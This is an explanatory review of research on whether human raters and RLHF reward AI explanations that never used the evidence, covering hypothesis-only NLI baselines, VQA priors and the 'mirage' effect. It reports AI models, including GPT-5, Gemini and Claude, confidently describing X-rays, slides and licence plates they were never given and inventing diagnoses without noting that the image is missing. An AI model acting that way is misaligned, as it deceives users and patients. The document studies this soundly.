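# Do Human Raters Reward Explanations That Never Used the Evidence?

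## Plausible, accurate and grounded explanations

Most AI models that answer questions can also explain their answers. A language model can give reasons for its reading of a contract clause, and a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, can list the details of a photograph that support its answer. People use these explanations to decide whether to trust an answer. Developers also ask people to compare pairs of responses, including the explanations, and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. But a model can write a fluent explanation of an image or passage it never received. If the people who grade explanations cannot detect this, or do not try to, training on their grades may produce more such explanations. The evidence on whether this happens in practice is uneven.

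### One X-ray, two explanations

Take an invented case. A 79-year-old with heart failure has been short of breath for a week. What does the chest X-ray show: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, a broken rib, or nothing abnormal? Two models choose fluid, which is the right answer. The first one explains:

> The angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, where fluid gathers when a patient stands, is blunted on both sides. The heart is enlarged. There is no collapsed lung and no fracture.

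The second one explains:

> Both lower corners of the lungs are hazy and rounded off, which is how fluid usually looks on an upright film. The heart shadow is wide, as expected in heart failure. The lungs reach the chest wall and the ribs are intact.

The first model received the X-ray and the second received only the question, but a reader can't tell this from the text. Real models can behave like the second one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had attached, wrote a tidy report with findings and an impression.

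The X-ray is the *evidence*, the input that should settle the question. The *prior* is what one can guess from the question and general knowledge before looking at the X-ray. Here one can guess a lot, because heart failure often causes fluid around the lungs and textbooks describe how that fluid typically looks. Each explanation is a *rationale*, the text a model writes to support its answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rationales that a model writes before answering, so that the answer builds on them, from justifications that it adds afterward. Either kind can fail to use the evidence.

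A rationale is *plausible* if it convinces a reader who judges from the text alone. It is *accurate to the evidence* if its statements about the evidence are true, however the model came to make them. It is *grounded* if the process that produced it used the evidence, so that different evidence would have changed the text in the right way. Both rationales above are plausible and, by stipulation, accurate, but only the first is grounded. One can test this by replacing the X-ray with a healthy patient's and asking the same question again. The first model should now describe sharp angles and a heart of normal size. The second model's input has not changed, so any change in its text is random variation.

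Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of exchange on eight systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, though with yes-or-no answers and no rationales. They replaced each radiograph with another patient's twice, once with the same label for the finding in question and once with the opposite label. A well-grounded system keeps its answer after the first swap and changes it after the second. One medical VLM, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label flipped and 13.6% when it did not, so its answers depended on the image but barely on whether the finding was present. This is why the definition needs the words "in the right way". Four systems did follow the image, but only partly, changing 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label flipped.

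### How the three properties come apart

A strong prior can make ungrounded text accurate. Lotfinia and colleagues used one block of 452 questions in which the finding is always present. A medical language model that received the question but no image scored 91.8% on this block, about 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B, one of the systems that did use the image. Answering Yes every time would have scored 100%. On another block, with 650 findings present and 750 absent, the same text-only model scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that a constant No would score. The model worked the same way on both blocks, and its accuracy fell only because its prior fit the patients in the second block less well.

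Correct answers can also come with false rationales. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4V gave flawed reasoning for more than a third of its correct answers to clinical image challenges, most often about what the image contained.

False rationales can be highly plausible. He and colleagues give the example of a VLM that was asked the time of day in a photograph taken in the afternoon and answered "noon". Its rationale cited a clock on a building, without giving the time on it, and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. Three existing scoring methods that examine only the text rated this rationale 0.98 for supporting the answer, 1.00 for adding information and 0.88 for agreeing with common sense. It scored 0.50 on He and colleagues' own measure, Visual Fidelity, which turns a rationale into yes-or-no questions about the image, has another model answer them with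 the image available, and takes the share of yes answers. Visual Fidelity is a workable measure of accuracy to the evidence, but it does not measure grounding, so the second X-ray rationale would score very well on it.

Grounded text can also be false. For example, a model whose output generally depends on the X-ray may still mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. A radiologist's terse note may be grounded and accurate but unconvincing to laypeople.

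A less obvious case comes from *ReXVQA*, a collection of roughly 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays by Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference explanations from radiologists' reports, without the images. The explanations are still grounded, because information from the evidence can reach the text indirectly. Here, a different X-ray would have led to a different report and so to a different explanation. When experts compared 200 of the questions with the images, they found one mismatch.

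In interpretability research, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a related distinction between plausibility and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is a stricter standard than grounding, since a rationale can depend on the X-ray and still misreport which part of it decided the answer. Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a plausible and objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

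Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against its reasoning would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. This seems only half right for grounding. A grader who has the X-ray can check accuracy, but can detect a lack of grounding only through the mistakes it causes. Over many patients, an ungrounded model will make such mistakes wherever a patient departs from the prior. In the single case above, though, even a careful radiologist looking at the film would find nothing to object to in the second rationale.

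### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, known as RLHF. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. They have it write two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices they train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which assigns a single number $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices:

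$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

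$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected.

In the optimisation stage that follows, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Raters take no part in this stage. The optimiser amplifies whatever regularities the reward model learned from their earlier choices. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, so optimising it too hard backfires.

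Suppose raters compare the two X-ray rationales under this procedure without having the film. If they find the rationales equally good, their choices split evenly, the fitted scores are equal, and optimisation does not favour the grounded one. If the second wins 60% of comparisons because its prose is smoother, its fitted score is about 0.4 higher, and optimisation favours text of that kind. "Raters cannot tell" and "raters prefer the ungrounded one" are therefore different hypotheses, because raters who cannot tell provide no safeguard against ungrounded explanations, whereas raters who prefer them create an incentive to produce them.

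Some developers train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, and some replace the human rater with an AI judge. Neither change determines what the judge could check. Current models also undergo other training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. A program that checked only the chosen option would give both X-ray rationales full marks. But it would penalise guessing from the prior whenever the prior was wrong for a patient, so this training may encourage grounding.

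### What a rater may be missing

*Evaluator access* is how much of the evidence a grader can see and has time to check. Access is most clearly lacking when the grader cannot see the evidence at all. He and colleagues discuss blind and low-vision users who ask a VLM about a photograph, and people who work with a robot or a software agent whose visual input they do not share. These people can judge an explanation only by its plausibility, and theoretical work on raters with partial information starts from this situation.

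Other raters have the evidence but little time to read it. One rater of Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words, according to the passage reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that workers on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes for tasks that could include comparing an answer with source sentences. In a survey of data workers by the American union CWA, more than half of those who work to an estimated task time felt that it was often too short for accurate work.

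Some raters also lack the expertise to judge the answers they are given, and more time does not fix this. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported, citing TechCrunch, that contractors who used to skip prompts outside their expertise were now told to rate the parts they understood and add a note. In the CWA survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained for. These are workers' own accounts, and Google disputes their bearing on model training. It told the Guardian, in a reply quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models".

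Even with the image in front of them, three radiology residents agreed with the answer key on only 66%, 70% and 77% of the 200 *ReXVQA* questions they answered. Rationales affect specialists too. In the reader study behind *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), full reasoning traces raised expert radiologists' confidence, helped them audit errors and shortened the time they took to finalise reports. These benefits depend on the trace being grounded, because an ungrounded trace gives radiologists no good reason to be more confident.

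### A chain of three links

The worry about human feedback can be stated as three claims: models can produce ungrounded rationales that look grounded, evaluators prefer these rationales or cannot tell them from grounded ones, and training on the evaluators' judgements makes ungrounded rationales more common. Each of the first two claims could be true even if the next one is false.

The claim about models would fail if text written without the evidence were reliably vaguer, more hedged or more often wrong. Researchers test this with *evidence ablation*, in which they withhold, swap or partly mask the evidence and measure how the output changes. They also use a *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives only part of the input, to measure how well a model can perform with that part alone. These tests can establish that models write plausible explanations without the evidence, but not how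 people respond to those explanations.

The best test of the claim about evaluators is to give the same rationales to *blind* evaluators, who grade without the evidence, and to *sighted* ones, who grade with it. Only experiments with human participants measure human preference directly. Audits of AI judges and reward models examine systems that increasingly stand in for human raters but may or may not share their weaknesses. Mathematical models of partially informed raters depend on assumptions about what a rater sees and believes, and how well those assumptions fit actual raters remains an open question. There is also good reason to expect this link to be weak, since grounded rationales may be more specific and coherent on average, in which case raters who reward plausibility would also reward grounding.

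*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) posited that the objectives of RLHF could be at odds with faithful self-explanation. Testing this conjecture about incentives requires training otherwise identical models on blind and on sighted judgements, then comparing how grounded their rationales are. Comparing an older commercial model with a newer one gives much weaker evidence, because the two differ in far more than their feedback. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that verdicts on faithfulness rest on proxies and can vary across tasks and models, so the result may also depend on the measure of grounding. Ratings cannot be that measure, because they would rise whether training had improved the model's use of X-rays or only its prose.

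## Early tests with part of the input removed

Researchers were withholding evidence from models years before models could explain their answers convincingly. Much of this early work used *natural language inference* (NLI), a task in which a system reads a *premise* and decides whether a second sentence, the *hypothesis*, must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). The premise is the evidence, and a system should not be able to determine the answer from a hypothesis such as "A man is asleep" alone, since it is true of some scenes and false of others.

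The *hypothesis-only* test is a partial-input baseline for this task. Researchers delete the premises from a dataset, train a new classifier on the remaining hypotheses and labels, and test it on hypotheses it has not seen. If the hypotheses contained no clues to their labels, the classifier could do no better than always giving the most common label, which would be right a third of the time with three equally common labels. In 2018, two research groups showed that classifiers could do much better.

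### How crowd workers gave the label away

SNLI, the first large NLI dataset in English, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers used Flickr photo captions as premises and asked crowd workers to write one hypothesis per label for each caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, fastText, is a simple one that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor that adds fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9%, against a baseline of 35.4%.

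Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test with a neural model on ten datasets. On six of them, the model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, measured on the development set for MultiNLI and on the test set for the others.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
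|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 85.3 | 85.3 |
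| SICK | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The gap is widest where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their writing habits explain most of it. Gururangan and colleagues give the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis drops detail, leaving only that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one adds a motive that the premise doesn't establish, that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". The contradiction adds a "not", so that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. Across half a million pairs, these habits link certain words to each label. "Outdoors" and "animal" suggest entailment, purposes and superlatives suggest neutral, and negation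 suggests contradiction. Length is also a clue, because half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

The instructions may have caused some of these *annotation artefacts*, which are patterns in data that come from how it was collected. Workers saw a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample answer for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the one for neutral.

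Poliak and colleagues noticed that workers often contradicted a caption by writing that its subject was sleeping, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the photograph shows. In their counts, 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all 52 containing "Nobody". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that hypotheses containing "nobody is" were also always contradictions. Each of these hypotheses is reasonable for its premise, so someone checking the data one pair at a time would pass them all.

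Classifiers could also predict labels from clues unrelated to crowd workers' habits. In FN+, a program made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a bad paraphrase, producing sentences such as "That is the road the system works", so bad grammar was a clue to the label. SPR covers properties of people and things, and the classifier could tell without any premise that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues treat success on SPR separately because it draws on knowledge of the world. Knowing that campaigns are not sentient will help a model elsewhere, but knowing that "Nobody" means contradiction helps only with sentences from workers who write that way. Still, both kinds of knowledge are part of the prior, and using them does not make an answer grounded.

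Hypotheses written by language models reveal their labels even more than those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and a third of the training premises. Hypothesis-only classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, so the two sets share some patterns. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they sampled, slightly more than for SNLI itself, so the GPT-4 data would still have passed an ordinary quality check.

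### Questions that give away their answers

In *visual question answering* (VQA) the evidence is an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a widely used dataset of 614,000 questions about 204,000 images and found that the opening words of a question often predicted its answer. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the image and rarely asked about something, such as a clock tower, that wasn't in it.

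Goyal and colleagues tried to remove the priors by pairing images. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both images in such a pair, so it must get at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, as might be expected for a question like "What color is the banana?" The resulting dataset, VQA v2, was therefore more balanced than the original but not fully balanced.

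On the original data, a question-only model scored 48.2%, and MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.4% with the image, a gain of about 12 points. When both models were trained and tested on the balanced data, they scored 43.0% and 59.1%, a gain of about 16 points. MCB had its lowest score on the balanced test, 54.2%, when it was trained on the unbalanced data, as one would expect if it had learned to rely on the priors in that data.

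Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, noted that the training and test questions in VQA v2 still had similar answer distributions, so any priors left in the training set also helped on the test. They re-sorted the data so that the priors differed between the two sets. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as every "What color is the" question whose answer is "white", and placed each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

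Accuracy dropped sharply for every model they tried on this split, which they named VQA-CP, for "changing priors". On the version built from VQA v2, the question-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, MCB from 59.7% to 36.3%, and SAN, another popular model, from 52.0% to 25.0%. Unfamiliar words can't explain the drop, because 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also appeared in training.

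MCB and SAN had the image throughout, so their losses are direct evidence that models with access to the evidence relied on the prior. The size of the losses is harder to interpret because the split makes the prior misleading, not just useless. A model that used the image fairly well but fell back on common answers in hard cases would still lose many points. A training method could also improve scores on VQA-CP by teaching a model to avoid common training answers, without making it use the image more. The split became a standard target for later training methods such as *MUTANT* (2020).

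### What a partial-input result proves

The models in these experiments are long obsolete, but researchers still use the test. Dataset builders now run it before release. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only classifier during training, so that the main model learns less from examples whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. The text-only medical model that Lotfinia and colleagues tested on chest X-ray questions is a recent partial-input baseline. In fact verification, where a system checks a claim against documents, *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that saw only the claim were competitive with models that also saw the evidence.

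The results have proved harder to interpret than the test was to run. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that NLI models "rely heavily" on artefacts even when they have the premise. They split the SNLI test set into the examples fastText got right without the premise and those it got wrong. DIIN, a leading model at the time, scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made a harsher split, with telltale phrases that all pointed to the correct label in one set and all pointed away from it in the other. InferSent, an older model, scored 97.2% and 58.9%, a gap of 38.3 points. RoBERTa, which was first trained on a large body of general text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%, which reduced the gap to 23.1 points.

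Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected to the inference that models ignore the premise. They argue that a person who learned the task from flawed examples could cheat when the premises were hidden, but might still learn to do it properly when the premises were visible. To test what models do, they took test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its first answer. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails it.

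An ordinary RoBERTa, trained on full SNLI pairs, mostly changed its answer correctly. For five of the six possible label changes, it was right on 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples, but when the label changed from neutral to entailment, it was right on only 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger nonetheless describe accuracy as consistently above 70%. The average over the six changes is about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Some of that drop may occur because the edited examples are harder or less natural. Still, the figures are consistent with a model that uses the premise but is also misled by patterns in the hypothesis, which would reconcile most of this result with the earlier ones.

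The influence of partial-input cues seems to vary in strength. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of experiment on more tasks and datasets, and found that models with the full input may still rely on these cues, depending on the task and the data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is now widely accepted, that a successful baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it".

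When a partial-input model fails, the result is no easier to interpret than when it succeeds. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a deliberately flawed dataset. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and only the combination reveals the label. For example, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. A classifier given only one half gets no information about the label from its code word, yet a model given both halves can score 100% from the code words alone.

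Real data has a milder version of the same problem. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples it had previously missed. In one of the newly correct examples, the model's answer depended on the evidence, but in the wrong way. The model called the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it also had the word "camera", and in the most similar training examples, children near a camera were smiling.

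*SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models had F1 scores of 77% to 88% with the premise and only 21% to 29% without it. Random guessing would score 33%. The low scores suggest that the hypotheses contain few simple giveaways, but, as with older datasets, they can't rule out shortcuts that need a word or two from the premise.

Some researchers also doubt that partial-input success is always a fault. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapted the test to large language models by giving them only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did the same with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning improved accuracy in about half of the choices-only cases, and the written traces, which passed tests of faithfulness,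 showed models working out what the missing question probably was. Balepur and colleagues consider this less problematic than exploiting a giveaway word. However, a model that can infer a likely question from its options may also be able to infer a likely image from a question, and then explain its answer by describing that image.

### Explaining without the premise

An explanation might be much harder to guess than a label, because there are only three labels and an explanation has to mention what the premise says. Camburu and colleagues tested this in 2018 with e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations written by people. Given only the hypothesis, a model could get about two-thirds of the labels right but produced a correct explanation less than a tenth of the time. If this held generally, asking a model for an explanation would be a good way to detect guessing.

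The experiment used a model that was small by later standards, and people had to check the explanations by hand. One reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, complained that there was no other way to find out how good the explanations were. More importantly, an explanation had to fit the premise to count as correct, so the result is about accuracy as judged by someone who has the evidence. It doesn't show how convincing the same explanations would be to someone without the evidence.

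In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020), Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text-only language model, to justify answers about images it never received. Crowd workers judged whether each rationale supported the answer, once with the image and once without. One task was a version of e-SNLI in which the photograph replaces the caption. For contradictions, workers approved GPT-2's rationales in 47% of judgements with the image and 74% without it. They approved human-written rationales about 80% of the time either way. On two question-answering datasets, hiding the image raised approval of GPT-2's rationales from 53% to 71% and from 47% to 68%.

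Part of the contrast with Camburu and colleagues comes from the set-up, since GPT-2 received the correct answer and only had to justify it. But whether workers could see the image clearly mattered too, and sometimes changed which model won. On contradictions, a version of GPT-2 that also received features of objects in the image beat the text-only version 61% to 47% when workers could see the image, but lost 70% to 74% when they could not. The second gap could be chance, since the sample had only 250 examples covering both contradictions and entailments. Other versions with visual input beat the text-only model under both conditions, so workers who could not see the image did not always prefer rationales generated without it.

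A later experiment casts doubt on the e-SNLI lesson even for judges who have the evidence. Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022), in *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, trained the language model T5 to give a label and an explanation, with or without information from the image. The judges always saw the image. On the visual version of e-SNLI, the explanations scored 65.4 out of 100 when the model had no image, and between 65.2 and 66.6 when it had one. On VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs, removing the image lowered the model's answer accuracy from as much as 74.7% to 43.4%, but lowered the explanation score only from around 76 to 70.8.

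These scores cover only explanations of correct answers, 300 for each model. A model without the image is more likely to be correct when the answer is easy to guess, and in those cases the explanation may be easy to guess too. The near-tie on e-SNLI could also mean that the versions with the image made poor use of it. Even so, on VQA-X the answer was harder to guess without the image than a passable explanation of it, the reverse of what Camburu and colleagues had found.

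## Vision-language models that describe images they were not given

By 2026, commercial VLMs that explain their answers at length had replaced the small models of the early experiments. That March, Asadi and colleagues tested several of the strongest ones without the images. The models often described an image anyway, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it was missing. Asadi and colleagues named this the *mirage* effect and distinguished it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets details wrong about an input it does have.

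### Two hundred questions without images

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and tissue slides to paintings, crowds and licence plates. Each question asks about an image, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the model receives only the text. The researchers added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

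All the models tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, gave confident visual detail about images they were not given more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a set of course notes on the work, lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney, with its tubules, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, with its branching fibres. Someone who saw both answers would know that at least one was wrong, but could not tell this from either answer alone.

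GPT-5 also labelled the responses. It read each one in isolation and decided whether the response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any response that did neither counted as a mirage, so the rate measures how often models failed to flag a problem. A one-word answer of "Spanish" to a question about a newspaper's language would count, even though it describes nothing.

Asadi and colleagues report no comparison of these labels with human ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compares human labels with those from the same judging prompt, run on a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini. Two annotators labelled 420 responses to blank or wrong images from versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a third settled their disagreements. On blank images the judge agreed well with the annotators. Kappa was at least 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement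 and 0 is the level expected by chance. On wrong images the judge counted too many mirages, in part because it could not identify responses that correctly described the picture the model had actually received. The blank-image result suggests that the Phantom-0 labels are sound enough to use, although a blank image is not quite the same as no image.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues added a type of instruction common in evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." It was meant to encourage grounding, but it raised the rate for nearly every model, in most cases to 90–100%. Models detected missing images more often in their consumer chat interfaces than through their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. That line is false, so a model could be faulted merely for relying on false information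 in its prompt. But the same situation could arise in a real application if an upload failed after the software had reported an attachment.

### Imagined scans and disease

The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole photograph, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, 200 times each, without providing any of the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were all common.

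Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without an image may answer as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question. Images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, so the model would describe the patient's scan as similar to published ones. The bias may not be general. The experiment used one model and a prompt that asked for a "final diagnosis", and the chest X-ray that GPT-5 invented for Phantom-0 was normal.

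### Benchmark scores with and without images

If models describe missing images this readily, they may also be able to pass tests of vision without them. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The models answered every question with the image or video and then again without it, under the same instructions. The *mirage score* is the ratio of the two accuracies:

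$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}} \times 100\%$$

Each model averaged between 70% and 80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* attributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance to the image.

That conclusion does not account for lucky guesses. The instructions for multiple-choice questions required the model to select an answer, and random guessing would get 20% of five-option questions right. It would also get about half of yes-or-no questions right, like those from VQA-RAD. The mirage score therefore has a minimum well above zero, and that minimum is highest for models that do badly with the image.

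*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) makes the floor easy to see by using pairs of images for which the same two-option question has opposite answers. A model that gives the same answer for both images without seeing them gets exactly one right. The model LLaVA scored 50% without images and about 54% with them. Its mirage score would be 93%, even though the text gives no clue to the answer.

A fairer ratio subtracts the chance level $c$ from both accuracies:

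$$\frac{A_{\text{without}} - c}{A_{\text{with}} - c}$$

GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (456 questions) and 61.5% with them. The mirage score is 71%, but the corrected ratio with $c$ = 20% is 57%. The table applies the same correction to the nine cases for which Asadi and colleagues give counts, using their stated option counts of five for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro. All figures are percentages.

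| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
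| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The five-option figure for MicroVQA is slightly inaccurate. Ahmed and colleagues calculated how often random guessing would succeed on a sample of 500 questions, and their result implies that some have fewer options and that chance is closer to 22%. That would lower GPT-5.1's corrected ratio from 57% to 55%.

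Even after the correction, the text alone accounts for more than half of the above-chance accuracy in five of the nine cases. Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate model on all three benchmarks when it had the images, and it lost the most accuracy without them. Its results contradict one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. This claim means that every mirage score is above 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro scored below 50% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

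Some of the blind accuracy may come from memorization. The instructions named the benchmark, and this alone raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested the effect. This suggests that the model had learned patterns, or even answers, from public copies of the questions. An explanation for a remembered answer is no more grounded in the image than an explanation for a guess.

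As with the older partial-input baselines, a high score without the image doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

### Pretending and guessing

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspected that this method misses many such questions. They tested GPT-5.1 in two modes on the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, with the images removed. In *mirage mode*, nothing indicated that an image was missing. In *guess mode*, the instructions said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason.

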